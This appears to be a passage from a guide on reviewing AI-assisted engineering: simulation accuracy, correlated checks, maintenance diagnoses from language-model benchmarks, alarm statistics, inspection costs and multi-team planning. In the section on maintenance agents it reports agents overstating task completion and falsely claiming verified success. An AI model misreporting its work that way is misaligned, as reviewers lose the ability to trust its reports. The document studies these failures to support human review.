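Choosing the best of many candidates adds to the problem. If a program evaluates 1,000 equally strong designs, and each strength estimate is off by a different random amount, typically about 3%, the top-ranked design will look nearly 10% stronger than it is. It ranks first because its strength was overestimated the most. The more candidates a system explores, the more the top design's figures need an independent check.

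The 20% is close to a real case. *OC6 Phase I* (Robertson, Gueydon and colleagues, 2020) followed up an earlier comparison in which design programs had understated the loads and motions of a floating wind platform by about that much. It notes that such a gap might be acceptable in some uses but is a concern for optimised designs. The AI Engineer uses a reference platform from the same series of international comparisons as a source for its starting dimensions.

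Newer simulations have narrowed the gap with measurements. *Second-order difference-frequency effects on floating wind turbine responses* (Zhang, Tosdevin and colleagues, 2026) reports wave-tank tests of a 1:70 model of a 15 MW floating turbine. In the three wave-only tests with the higher or steeper waves, the simplest simulation understated the variation in the platform's slow back-and-forth drift by 37% to 70%. A simulation that included the forces from pairs of waves acting together understated it by 10% to 18%. But this simulation sometimes overstated the most extreme peaks, so a reviewer cannot correct its results by adding a fixed percentage.

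The same experiment shows why missing load cases matter. In moderate wind, gusts caused most of the turbine's drift, and even the simplest simulation came within 14% of the measurements. In wind of 20 metres per second with higher waves, that simulation understated the drift by up to 47%. Someone who tested it only in moderate wind would have concluded that it was good enough.

Zwind includes these more complete forces. But Yu and colleagues accept that breaking waves, slamming and some other effects need tank tests or simulations that need a lot of computing power, neither of which the AI Engineer can arrange. They cite one load case by number, DLC 6.1, which covers extreme seas. A reviewer should also ask for DLC 1.6, the case Zhang and colleagues tested, in which the turbine keeps running in a severe sea.

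### When the checker makes the same mistake

A second calculation can reveal an error in the first only if it does not repeat that error. The AI Engineer's automated reviewer uses figures from the design process, so if a simulation overstates the fatigue life, the fatigue score will be too high. Running Zwind again with the same input would give the same answer, which would look like confirmation.

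| Second check | What it can catch | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same program, same input | A corrupted or outdated result | Nearly everything else |
| Same program, input rebuilt from the drawings | Wrong dimensions, units or supports | Errors in the program or its theory |
| Different program, same theory | Programming errors | Physical effects that the theory omits |
| Different theory, or a hand estimate | Some omitted effects, if they are large | A misread specification, if both used it |
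| Physical test | Effects that nobody modelled | Conditions that nobody tested |

Buying a second program may help less than it seems. In the study by Robertson and colleagues, participants from universities, engineering firms and classification societies modelled the same floating platform with a variety of tools. None predicted its slow drift in irregular waves to within the measurement uncertainty. Some participants had adjusted their models to match simpler tests, but a closer match in those tests did not generally produce a better prediction for the platform.

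Different AI models can also misread a request in the same way. In one of the factory tasks, the request said that demand had doubled, but the factory model supplied with it already included the increase. Two different Claude models made nine attempts between them, and doubled the demand again every time. A reviewer who had asked a second Claude model to redo the work would probably have received the same wrong answer and felt reassured.

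Separately built models are still useful when their users investigate disagreements. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira also asked an agent to rebuild a published simulation of a workshop that welds foundations for offshore wind turbines. Three versions written as ordinary code agreed closely with each other, but all ran about 6% slower than the experts' original. The researchers traced the difference to an error in the original, where one operation used the wrong crane. After they corrected the original, all nine models that agents built from the corrected description matched it to within 0.4%.

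Before the correction, the agents' models that came closest to the published answer were ones in which the agent had simplified some of the rules, so matching a trusted figure was a poor sign of quality. Each coded version cost about $2 and took a quarter of an hour, so cost is no longer much of a reason to skip a second model. Finding out why two models disagree takes more work, and the schedule should leave time for it.

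### A system with published tests of its checker

Luo and colleagues built a system for much simpler structures, namely two-dimensional beams, trusses and frames. Language-model agents propose the dimensions, a solver calculates the forces and a separate program applies the Chinese design codes. If the design breaks a limit, the agents receive the exact violation, such as a beam bending 21% too far, and try again up to ten times.

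The researchers tested the solver before relying on it. Its results for ten standard cases must be within 1% to 3% of hand solutions or of separate models in ANSYS, a widely used commercial program. Anyone who changes the solver has to repeat these tests. The system also checks that each model has supports and loads before solving it and applying the code limits.

Across 44 design cases, the share of results that met the design code rose from 56.8% without the repair loop to 98.6% with it. Using five specialised agents instead of a single prompt made a difference only with the loop on. About six of 440 runs still failed. All were frames with the wrong layout, which the system cannot fix because it changes only sizes and materials. It marked these designs as failed and left the decision to the engineer.

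Any code violation caps a design's overall score at 60, below the system's target of 70, so a low-cost but non-compliant design cannot reach the target through its other scores. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that their system optimises the same score that it uses to judge quality, a weakness the AI Engineer shares. They therefore report independent measures such as material use, which fell by 5.8%, and the lowest safety factor, which fell on average from about 10.4 to 6.7. A safety factor of 6.7 is still ample, but the loop used up margin that would otherwise have covered errors in the model.

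Even the 98.6% depends on the system's own code checker, which guides the repairs and is also used to judge whether they worked. If the programmers left out a rule, a design could break it and still count as compliant. Luo and colleagues have left a blind comparison by registered engineers to future work. In their experiments, a script answered for the user whenever the system asked for confirmation, so nobody has yet measured how often a person would approve a wrongly modelled beam after looking at its picture.

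## Reviewing a maintenance recommendation

A maintenance recommendation is harder to check than a strength calculation, which an engineer can repeat at any time and get the same answer. The machine keeps wearing while people decide, and often nobody can confirm the fault without stopping the machine and opening it. The reviewer therefore has to check the facts behind the recommendation and also judge how likely a failure is and whether an inspection is worth the cost.

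### One pump, from sensor reading to feedback

In many plants and buildings, engineers write the rules that set off alarms, and a technician then works out what is wrong. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can do the technician's part. One case is a pump with a variable-speed drive, which should change the motor's speed to keep the water pressure at a set value. The alarm goes off when several conditions have held for two hours, including that the pump is running, the drive's output equals its average for the day, and the pressure is more than 4 pounds per square inch away from the set value.

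The model Mistral Large concluded that a pressure sensor needed calibration, repair or replacement. Its explanation was that the drive's output was steady, so the pump was working normally and the sensor reading was probably wrong. A maintenance expert rated this explanation 2 out of 10. The rule is meant to detect a drive that should be changing speed but isn't, perhaps because somebody left it in manual mode, so the steady output was the symptom. The question listed four possible causes but not a drive in manual mode, so a reviewer who only compared the four would have missed it too.

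Suppose the system goes on to propose a new sensor and drafts a work order. The table continues the case with invented details.

| Step | This pump | What the reviewer should see | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | Pressure 6 psi too low | Raw readings for the past week, any gaps, and the date of the last calibration | Yes, by taking another reading |
| Alarm | Conditions held for two hours | The exact rule, the values that met it, and how often this alarm has been right | Yes, though silencing it may hide a real fault |
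| Diagnosis | Faulty sensor | Other possible causes, and a test that would tell them apart | Yes, until somebody acts on it |
| Proposed action | Replace the sensor | The cost, and the risks of acting and of waiting | Yes |
| Work order | Technician, part and date | The right pump, priority and shutdown instructions | Only until work starts |
| Feedback | Technician closes the job | What the technician found, and whether the pressure recovered | Somebody can correct the record, but not recover a discarded part |

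Raw readings matter because a summary can hide that there was nothing to analyse. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes a request to predict a chiller's energy use for the coming week. The chiller had been switched off for days and had drawn no power, so the right response is that there is not enough data. A reviewer who saw only a forecast made from those zeros might not notice the problem.

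The work order is the last point at which a reviewer can easily stop a maintenance job. In the records Zhou and Patel used, a work order includes the equipment's identifier and location, a description and type of work, separate priorities for the task and the equipment, target dates and labour hours. If the diagnosis is correct but the identifier is wrong, the crew will go to a healthy pump. Once work starts, evidence of what caused the problem also begins to disappear. If the technician replaces the sensor and resets the drive on the same visit, nobody will know which solved the problem.

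Feedback is often the weakest step. Many of the work orders in Zhou and Patel's records were unlabelled free text, full of jargon and sometimes incomplete, so the researchers had to use a language model to assign failure codes afterwards. If a technician writes only "fixed", nobody can tell from the record whether the diagnosis was right. The alarm rules behind DiagnosticIQ had better feedback. Engineers tracked the savings for six months after acting on an alarm and used the results to refine the rules, which grew from 18 to 118 over seven years.

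### Why most alarms can be false

A supplier may advertise that its system flags 90% of faults and raises a false alarm on only 5% of sound machines. The reviewer needs a different figure, the share of alarms that are right, and this also depends on how common faults are. In an illustrative plant with 1,000 pumps, 2% are faulty:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 18 | 2 | 20 |
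| Sound | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms (27%) are right. False alarms outnumber true ones because sound pumps outnumber faulty ones 49 to 1. If 10% of the pumps were faulty, 67% of the same system's alarms would be right, and if only 0.2% were faulty, about 3.5% would be. The same system can therefore seem much worse at a new plant, where fewer pumps are faulty, than at an old one. Real alarms can be at least as unreliable as these 67. One of the requests that Zhou and Patel gave their agent assumes that 80% of alerts are likely to be spurious.

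The two faulty pumps without an alarm never reach the reviewer, like the damaged parts that the thermography tool left unmarked. Inspecting only flagged pumps can also hide a decline in the system's performance. If the system flagged only half of the 20 faulty pumps, technicians would find ten true alarms and 49 false ones. They would find almost the same if the system still flagged 90% of faulty pumps but only 11 pumps were faulty. Ten faulty pumps would be running without an alarm in the first case, and one in the second. Somebody has to inspect unflagged pumps to tell these cases apart.

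The unflagged pumps to be checked should be chosen at random, because technicians will otherwise pick the ones they already suspect. A single sample can easily miss faults. If ten of the unflagged pumps are faulty, a sample of 100 has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of them, but if only two are faulty, the chance is one in five. Even if the sample contains no faults, nearly 3% of the unflagged pumps could still be faulty. A plant can spread the sample over a year and check the pumps quickly with a handheld vibration meter, as long as that check can detect the fault in question.

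### When an inspection is worth its cost

A reviewer who knows that three in four alarms are false needs to compare the cost of an inspection with the cost of a failure before deciding whether to ignore them.

Let *p* be the probability that the pump fails before the next planned inspection. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a failure. Inspecting it costs the price of the inspection, assuming for now that this prevents the failure. Inspection is therefore the cheaper choice when:

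*p* > inspection cost ÷ failure cost

If an inspection costs €2,000 and a failure costs €50,000, the threshold is 2,000 ÷ 50,000, or 4%. If every faulty pump in the example would fail before its next planned inspection, a flagged pump has a 27% chance of failing by then, well above the threshold, while an unflagged pump has a chance of about 0.2%, well below it.

| Policy | Inspections | Failures | Total cost |
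|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect no pumps | €0 | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Inspect all 1,000 | €2,000,000 | €0 | €2,000,000 |
| Inspect the 67 flagged pumps | €134,000 | €100,000 | €234,000 |

Acting on alarms that are mostly false saves more than three-quarters of the cost of doing nothing. But a faulty pump may not fail before its next planned inspection. If only one in ten would, the probability that a flagged pump fails before then drops to 2.7%, and the alarm no longer justifies spending €2,000. A reviewer therefore cannot decide from a "27% probability of a fault" without a time period.

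The rule also assumes that the inspection finds every fault, that repairs cost nothing extra, and that everything that matters can be measured in money. The first two are easy to relax. If the inspection finds 80% of faults and a planned repair costs €10,000, each fault found saves €40,000 instead of €50,000. The threshold becomes 2,000 ÷ (0.8 × 40,000), or about 6%.

Other problems need more than a change to the formula:

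- **Safety limits.** If a law, a design code or the manufacturer requires an inspection, a low probability of failure is no reason to skip it. The rule can justify inspecting sooner than the limit but never later.
- **Uncertain probabilities.** A model's "5%" may not mean that one such pump in 20 fails. The plant has to compare past forecasts with what happened. If pumps that the model put at 5% failed only 2% of the time, they belong below the threshold. Where the plausible range runs from 1% to 15%, a cheap further test is usually better than arguing about the exact figure.
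- **Damage from the inspection.** Opening a pump can let in dirt or spoil a seal. If one inspection in 25 causes a failure that would not otherwise have happened, each inspection costs an extra €2,000 on average, and the threshold doubles to 8%.
- **Learning about the system.** The formula counts only the failure that an inspection might prevent. It would never justify opening a randomly chosen unflagged pump, although the plant needs some of those inspections to find out what the system misses.

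### When the model may know more than the reviewer

These calculations help in deciding whether to inspect a pump, but not in working out what is wrong with it. DiagnosticIQ is the most detailed test of diagnosis. De Silva and colleagues turned 118 expert-written rules, covering 16 types of equipment, into 6,690 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 29 models. Most questions list the conditions behind an alarm and ask for the most likely cause or the right action. More than half are about air handling units, which heat, cool and circulate the air in buildings.

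Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, averaging 73.6% across equipment types, with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro less than a point behind. When the researchers offered ten answers instead of four, Claude's score dropped by 13.8 points, and its score on pumps fell below 35%. Small differences between models mean little because each rule produced dozens of similar questions, and the researchers estimate that the test is only about as informative as 130 independent questions. The newest models tested date from early 2026, so current models may do better.

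Reversing the conditions produced a more worrying result. The researchers swapped "greater than" and "less than", so that the original action no longer followed, and added "none of the above" as the correct answer. Opus 4.6 still gave the old answer 63% of the time and chose the correct one only 21% of the time. None of the eight models tested this way was right more than 24% of the time. Some models may just avoid "none of the above", but that would also be a problem in maintenance, where the right response to an alarm is sometimes to do nothing.

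The models seem to match an alarm to a familiar type and give the usual answer for that type. If someone has entered a rule with the wrong sign, the model may still give the usual diagnosis, with a convincing explanation. Ordinary software should check whether the alarm's conditions hold, because this is simple arithmetic and the models are weak at it. Each extra mathematical or comparison operation in a question cut Opus 4.6's odds of a correct answer by about 47%. A plant can also repeat the reversal test on its own alarms before buying a system.

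Nine engineering practitioners answered 40 of the questions and averaged 45%, with scores from 25% to 67.5%. The 29 models averaged 56% on the same questions, and seven of them beat the highest-scoring practitioner. All nine practitioners missed the same 12 questions, although the rule authors had classed them as entry-level. The top model answered ten of those 12 correctly. Practitioners who had worked with chillers and air handling units did no better than the rest.

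None of the nine practitioners had the fault-detection credentials of the people who wrote the rules, so this is not a comparison with specialists. They also worked from text alone, without manuals or seeing the machine, and some of the expected answers were vague, such as "Larger AHU problem" (AHU stands for air handling unit). Still, many people who approve work orders are probably more like these practitioners than like those who wrote the rules, so a plant should not assume that its reviewer will recognise a wrong diagnosis by reading it.

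A reviewer who knows less than the model can still test a diagnosis by asking what else would be true if it were right. If a pump's pressure sensor is faulty, a handheld gauge will show a different pressure. If the pump's drive is stuck, it will not respond when a technician changes the speed setting. Both tests take a few minutes. The system should propose such tests, but someone who knows the equipment should add to the list, because the model may have left out the real cause.

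A reviewer's hunch may be worse than the model's answer, so reviewers should base a rejection on a reading, a test or a fact that the system did not have. Reviewers often have such facts. For example, they may know that a pump is noisy because of work next door, or that the plant will retire it next month.

### Agents that use maintenance tools

An agent that drafts a work order must find the right data, run the analysis and fill in the form. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 99 tasks with 39 tools for jobs such as forecasting remaining life, classifying faults and comparing maintenance costs. AssetOpsBench has 141 tasks based on data from four chillers and two air handling units.

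| Test | Best result | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|
| AssetOpsBench, by Patel and colleagues | 65% of tasks completed, by GPT-4.1 | Overstated completion, poor recovery from errors |
| PHMForge, by Li and colleagues | 80.8%, by Claude Opus 4.6 | Correct tools in the wrong order |
| Chiller work order agent, by Zhou and Patel | 72% of 36 requests without extra retries, by a small Granite model | Code that did not run, badly formatted output |

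The work order agent's failures are mostly easy to notice because a program that stops with an error produces no work order. The other two tests found failures that look like success. In 122 cases, agents in AssetOpsBench claimed to have completed more than they had. In PHMForge, agents normally have to check their predictions against known results. Without that requirement, the apparent completion rate rose from 81% to 99.7%, but the rate of false claims of success was 31%, with errors three to five times the permitted size. A reviewer should therefore ask for the result of the check rather than accept a status of "verified".

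Performance also depends heavily on the setting. Agents completed 84.1% of PHMForge tasks on familiar equipment, but only 42.7% when they had to transfer from bearings to motors. They completed 74.6% when the data came with the request, and 53.3% when they had to find it themselves. PHMForge includes no pumps or building cooling equipment, so even its best score is weak evidence of how an agent would perform on the pump in the example. In AssetOpsBench, the best completion rate fell from 65% to 46% when agents had to plan all their steps in advance. Letting agents ask for clarification raised one model's rate from 59% to 66%.

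Smaller models did especially poorly on work orders in AssetOpsBench. One solved 2 of the 36 work order tasks and 15 of the 20 sensor data tasks, and another solved 7 and 12. A system that reads sensor data well can therefore still be poor at deciding which maintenance job to book.

Predicting the next job is another weak point. Zhou and Patel used past work orders to predict the type of the next one, and were right 29.4% of the time for one chiller and 65.4% for another. The most common type made up 30.4% of the first chiller's work orders and 68.3% of the second's, where it was routine maintenance. Always guessing the most common type would have done about as well on both, if these shares and the accuracy figures cover similar periods. A reviewer should ask for this comparison whenever a supplier quotes the accuracy of a forecast.

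Rankings on such tests may not carry over to new tasks. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports on a competition based on AssetOpsBench with 149 registered teams. For agents that carried out whole tasks, scores on public tasks did not predict scores on hidden ones (correlation −0.13), but this comparison covered only 13 entries. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, treat that result as only suggestive. They find firmer evidence in the planning part of the competition, where the rankings correlated (0.69) but hidden scores averaged 11.3 points lower. IBM sells maintenance software and employs some of the researchers behind DiagnosticIQ, PHMForge, AssetOpsBench and the work order agent, so agreement between these tests is weaker support than it would be from unrelated groups.

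### Results from working sites

Field evidence from 2025 and 2026 is much scarcer. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system evaluated on about 1,500 machines and other assets at 14 sites. The system combines work orders, meter readings and lists of known failure types, and labels each asset "Normal", "Needs Attention" or "Not Enough Data". It only gives advice and cannot start work.

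Two features of the system are worth copying. First, it labels assets with sparse records "Not Enough Data" instead of forcing a diagnosis, and a substantial share of the assets received that label. Second, a separate program applies fixed rules to the same evidence and compares its category with the language model's. The categories matched about 70% of the time when the model had only a general prompt, and about 90% when the prompt spelled out the criteria. The remaining mismatches are a good place for a reviewer to start.

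Practitioners said that collecting the evidence for one asset by hand takes about 20 to 30 minutes. The system produces its summary in 15 to 30 seconds, though a person still has to check it. Practitioners overrode the system mainly because of local knowledge or planned changes in operation.

The evaluation measured agreement with the rules and whether statements matched the evidence. It did not measure whether the recommended repairs were right or prevented any failures. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged the statements and found fewer than 1% unsupported. In PHMForge, the same model agreed with experts about the quality of test tasks less than the experts agreed with each other. The deployment is therefore good evidence that such a system can run on messy records and help people decide where to look first, but weak evidence about the quality of its diagnoses.

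Patel and colleagues also report that an expert confirmed that more than 90% of answers were correct on 42 tasks from a live deployment. On 15 tasks about compressors in metro trains, the completion rate was 26.7%. Neither figure comes from a trial that counted breakdowns. A convincing trial would compare similar machines with and without the system for long enough to see failures, and count missed faults and unnecessary repairs as well as hours saved.

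### Approve, ask, defer or escalate

Until such trials exist, a plant has to rely on checking each recommendation. The reviewer can first ask whether a safety limit applies, then whether the evidence is sound, and only then whether the action is worth its cost. The examples in the table are invented and use the 4% threshold.

| Decision | When to choose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The readings are real, the diagnosis has survived a test, the risk is above the threshold, and the work order matches the diagnosis | A second vibration reading confirms a worn bearing, with a 27% chance of failure before the next visit |
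| Ask for more evidence | A cheap test could change the decision, and there is time to do it safely | Check whether the drive responds before ordering a sensor |
| Defer | The risk is below the threshold and no safety limit applies | A 1% chance of failure before a planned visit in six weeks |
| Escalate | A safety limit applies, the evidence conflicts and no quick test can settle it, or the decision is beyond the reviewer's knowledge or authority | The pump supplies a fire sprinkler system |

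A second test costs money and can also be wrong. Suppose a €100 check on each of the 67 flagged pumps correctly clears 40 of the 49 false alarms but also clears one faulty pump, which then fails at a cost of €50,000. The plant saves €82,000 by not inspecting those 41 pumps. After subtracting €6,700 for the checks and the cost of the failure, it is €25,300 better off. If the check cleared two faulty pumps and both failed, the plant would lose money.

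A request for evidence needs a deadline, or the maintenance will be deferred without anyone having decided to defer it. In the meantime the plant can often take a precaution that is easy to reverse, such as switching to a standby pump. A decision to defer needs a review date and a threshold for reviewing it sooner, such as a 20% rise in vibration.

If an alarm returns soon after a repair, the first diagnosis was probably wrong or incomplete, so the reviewer should escalate the problem instead of approving the same repair again. Recommendations to leave equipment alone also need review, for the same reason that postponed corrosion inspections on aircraft do.

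The reviewer should ask for more evidence about the pump with the steady drive. In one hypothetical outcome, a technician tries to speed up the drive, but nothing happens because somebody left it in manual mode after a service. The technician switches it back to automatic and the pressure recovers. The reviewer cancels the order for a new sensor and records the cause as "drive left in manual" so the next person who sees this alarm checks the drive first.

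## Planning across teams without a single planner

A work order can be right for one pump and still clash with another team's plans. For example, a technician may arrive to service the pump on the day electricians have cut its power. In decentralised planning, several teams or agents each decide their own part of the work and reconcile their plans through an agreed procedure.

Teams plan separately for practical reasons. A structural engineer can't judge a change to a control system. A turbine manufacturer may not share its failure records with the owner of a wind farm, and its warranty contract may let it schedule its own repairs. Crews at each site learn about local weather, access and spare parts before anyone at head office does. A single planner would need all this information and the authority to act on it.

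### Coordination by meeting and chat

Some teams split the work without agreeing on how to reconcile it. In *Toward AI-Augmented Cooperative Engineering Workflows*, Sadik, Joublin and colleagues (2026) surveyed student teams in the European Rover Challenge, which design and build a rover within one academic year. They received 104 responses from 14 teams. About 70% of respondents worked in teams organised by subsystem, such as mechanics, electronics or software.

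Among group leaders, 90% assigned tasks verbally in meetings and 70% through chat. Only 3%, or about one person, consistently used project management tools. About 23% of respondents to a question about tasks had worked on tasks that nobody had formally assigned.

The problems appeared when teams put the parts together. When asked about rework, 61% of respondents said they went back and forth between testing and integration, and 48% said they returned from testing to design. Parts that did not fit together caused conflicts for 42%, and unclear responsibilities caused them for 34%. Many teams estimated that they spent 20% to 40% of their time redoing earlier work.

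AI tools had not solved this. Most respondents (79%) used them, but mainly for separate technical tasks such as coding, CAD and debugging. They most wanted help coordinating the project, tracing requirements and finding incompatible subsystems. Sadik and colleagues propose an assistant for this but have not tested it.

These are students' own accounts, and some teams lose most of their members each year, so the percentages probably don't apply to engineering firms. The survey can't show that informal assignment caused the rework. But it suggests that giving each team a better AI tool does little to close the gaps between teams.

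### Announcing, bidding and awarding

The contract net is a procedure for deciding who does which task. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed it for networks of computers and demonstrated it in a simulation of sensors that track vehicles. Any member of the network can be the manager of one task and a contractor for another. In an illustrative wind farm, it could work like this:

1. The manager announces a task, with the conditions for bidding, the information a bid must contain and a deadline. Here, the owner's planning agent announces a gearbox inspection, open only to crews with a qualified technician.
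2. Eligible contractors compare the task with others on offer and decide whether to bid. Crew A offers 12 June for €9,000. Crew B offers 17 June for €6,000, because it will already be nearby.
3. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract. If the gearbox can wait until 17 June, crew B gets the job.
4. The contractor does the work and reports the result. It can also divide the task and become the manager of the smaller contracts.
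5. The manager processes the report. It can end the contract early, or announce the task again if the contractor fails.

A person who has to approve the job should do so before the manager awards the contract, because bids in Smith's version are binding. That person should also decide what counts as a satisfactory bid. In Smith's simulation, the manager awards a contract as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives, so crew A could win just by answering first.

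If nobody bids, the manager can ask contractors whether they are busy, ineligible or more interested in other tasks. The answer matters for safety. If every crew is busy with better-paid work, someone with authority over the crews has to step in, but if no crew is eligible, the owner has to find one that is.

Bids from language-model agents are harder to judge than bids from the computers Smith had in mind. *COALESCE* (2025) points out that these agents' skills are difficult to measure and that their performance varies. An agent might offer a date that its crew's vessel cannot meet. *Multi-Agent Scheduling with LLM-Assisted Contract Net Negotiation for Stream Processing* (2026) describes one safeguard, in which agents negotiate and revise their offers while a conventional program enforces the hard limits. That system schedules computing work, but a wind farm could have a program check the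 vessel's bookings and the technician's certificate before each award.

Smith considered the contract net best suited to fairly independent tasks, and inspecting one gearbox is usually such a task. Two teams that have to agree on a single date or dimension need a different procedure.

### Agreeing on a shared number

In consensus optimisation, each team minimises its own cost plus a penalty for disagreeing on a shared quantity. Boyd, in *Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers*, gives the update formulas. Team *i* has a cost fᵢ(x) that depends on the shared quantity x. The current shared value is z, yᵢ is the team's "price" for disagreeing, and ρ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. Each round has three steps:

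1. Each team proposes the value that suits it best, given the penalty: xᵢ = the x that minimises fᵢ(x) + yᵢ(x − z) + (ρ/2)(x − z)²
2. A collector, which can be a simple program, averages the proposals, adjusted for the prices: new z = average of (xᵢ + yᵢ/ρ)
3. Each team updates its price: new yᵢ = yᵢ + ρ(xᵢ − new z)

The teams don't have to share their cost functions. The price builds up while a team's proposal differs from the shared value, and this pushes the team's next proposal closer to that value.

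Suppose two teams need the same plant shutdown in week x. The mechanical team prefers week 2 because a bearing is wearing out, and its cost in thousands of euros is (x−2)². The electrical team prefers week 6 because a part will arrive late, and its cost is (x−6)². The teams start from week 2, with both prices at zero and ρ = 2.

| Round | Mechanical team proposes | Electrical team proposes | Shared week | Prices |
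|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | −2 and 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | −3 and 3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 3.75 | −3.5 and 3.5 |
| Eventually | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 and 4 |

They settle on week 4, which has the lowest total cost, at €4,000 for each team. The final prices show that each team would save money at a rate of €4,000 per week if the date moved slightly towards the one it prefers.

The method is guaranteed to find the best answer only under certain conditions, chiefly that the costs are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on a cost curve never passes below the curve. Many engineering choices don't meet this condition. If the plant can hire a crane only in week 2 or week 6, a compromise of week 4 is useless. Averaging two standard pipe sizes can likewise give a size that nobody makes. People should settle such choices by comparing the available options.

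### Who decides whose costs count more

Suppose somebody weights the mechanical team's cost three times as heavily. The total to minimise becomes 3(x−2)² + (x−6)². Its slope is zero at the minimum, so 6(x−2) + 2(x−6) = 0 and x = 3. The shutdown moves a week earlier, although nothing about the plant has changed.

In week 3, the mechanical team's actual cost is €1,000 and the electrical team's is €9,000, for a total of €10,000 instead of €8,000. The extra €2,000 may be justified if the mechanical team's figure leaves out something important, such as disruption to customers. Otherwise, the weight has added €2,000 for no benefit. The software would report either date as optimal, because each is the best answer for the weights used.

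The weights determine which team compromises more, so a named person must be responsible for them. This should be someone with authority over both teams, such as the plant manager, who records the reason for each weight and approves any change. That person also has to check the cost functions, because a team that exaggerates its costs threefold gets the same result as one with three times the weight. In this example, ρ affects only how quickly the teams agree, so a specialist can choose it.

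Safety limits should stay outside this calculation. If the bearing is unsafe after week 3, the shutdown must happen by then, however heavily the electrical team's cost is weighted.

### Two safe plans and no cooling

A plant has two cooling pumps and needs one of them running. The mechanical team plans to replace a seal on pump A on Tuesday, and checks that pump B is working. The electrical team plans to test the motor of pump B on Tuesday, and checks that pump A is working. In each team, a competent engineer approves the plan. (The example is illustrative.)

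| Plan for Tuesday | Pump A | Pump B | Pumps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical team's plan alone | Out of service | Running | 1 |
| Electrical team's plan alone | Running | Out of service | 1 |
| Both plans together | Out of service | Out of service | 0 |

Each approval was correct for the plan under review but relied on an assumption that the other plan made false. More careful reviews within each team would not help unless they covered the other team's plan. Similarly, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a security guarantee for a single AI agent does not carry over when one agent uses another as a tool.

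Under the contract net, both pump jobs could go to excellent crews. Consensus optimisation would help only if someone had included the pumps in the problem. Each engineer is also responsible only for their own team's plan, so the plant needs someone to be responsible for the combined plans.

That person owns the interface, meaning a point where one team's decisions affect another's work. An interface can be a pipe connection, a power supply or, in this case, the cooling water. Its owner must be able to refuse either job. Past clashes and rework are a good guide to which interfaces need an owner.

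The owner then turns the requirement into a shared constraint that at least one cooling pump must be running at all times. Both teams' planning systems have to read this constraint from the same place, such as a version-controlled description of the plant. They also have to check it and book the pump in one step. Otherwise, two agents looking at the calendar at the same moment would both see two available pumps and could each book one. The first booking should therefore block the second pump automatically. The block doesn't cover jobs arranged outside the system, such as when a technician books one by phone.

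Checking the combined plan catches clashes that don't show up in the bookings. Software puts every approved job on one timeline and tests the constraints for each hour, using the planned state of the equipment instead of today's. It has to repeat the test after every change or delay. If the seal replacement due on Monday runs into Tuesday, a plan that passed on Friday is no longer safe.

Some clashes need a human decision. A change board brings together the affected teams, with a chair who decides if they disagree. For the pumps, the board could move the motor test to Thursday or hire a temporary pump. The board should see only changes that affect a listed interface, or it will become a bottleneck and people will avoid it. In an emergency, the plant can let the duty manager decide at once and have the board review the decision afterwards.

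### A chief engineer agent

*Engineering.ai* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a coordinating AI agent, the "Chief Engineer", that divides a request into tasks for four specialist agents, which handle aerodynamics, noise, structures and optimisation. The agents exchange results through files. For example, the structural agent reads the aerodynamic loads from a named file, so a reviewer can later trace where a load came from.

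Xu and colleagues tested the system on one small aluminium drone wing. It ran 12 airflow simulations on four wing profiles, chose a profile, then analysed 432 versions of the internal structure. No run failed or needed manual help, and the whole process took two to three hours. The researchers conclude that the system is trustworthy, but a run that finishes can still give a wrong or unhelpful answer.

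The choice of profile shows why. No two profiles were simulated at the same combination of speed and angle, so differences in their results partly reflect the test conditions. The selection formula gave aerodynamic efficiency a weight of 0.6 and low noise 0.4, although the request was to "focus on minimizing noise". The weights did little harm only because the predicted noise was the same for all four profiles at any given speed. In separate tests against measurements, the noise predictions had typical errors of 4.2 to 6.3 decibels, more than the 3.1-decibel difference between the slowest and fastest cases.

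The headline result is an 18% reduction in stress, from 274 megapascals in the best simulated wing to 224 in the final one. The workflow includes a full simulation of the final wing, but the published 224 is a statistical model's prediction. Its uncertainty is 51 megapascals either way, so the true stress could be close to 274.

The system also fixed the wing profile before the structural agent started work, so that agent could not propose a different one. The test therefore shows that the agents can pass work along a chain, but not that the chief engineer agent can settle a conflict between them. All the agents ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they may make the same mistakes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes makes physically implausible suggestions and that some of its decisions are hard to trace.

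### One coordinator or direct negotiation?

A central coordinator assigns the work and combines the results. In peer negotiation, the teams or agents settle these matters among themselves.

| | Central coordinator | Peer negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fewer messages, but a slow team or coordinator can delay everyone | More messages, but a free team can take over waiting work |
| Single point of failure | The coordinator | None in the negotiation itself, though a shared calendar can be one |
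| Traceability | One record of decisions, if the coordinator keeps reasons | Decisions scattered across many exchanges, unless a shared log collects them |

When teams coordinate directly with each other, the number of messages grows quickly with the number of teams. Ten teams need 45 lines of communication if they all deal with each other, but only ten if each deals with a coordinator.

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested teams of up to five AI agents on programming tasks. When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the typical team worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When agents chose their own tasks, it worked only 0.88 times as fast as a single agent. Self-organising agents overwrote each other's files and started tasks before the steps they depended on were complete. Their teams typically failed 19 tests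 along the way, compared with 4 for teams with assigned tasks, but spent less time waiting for slow agents.

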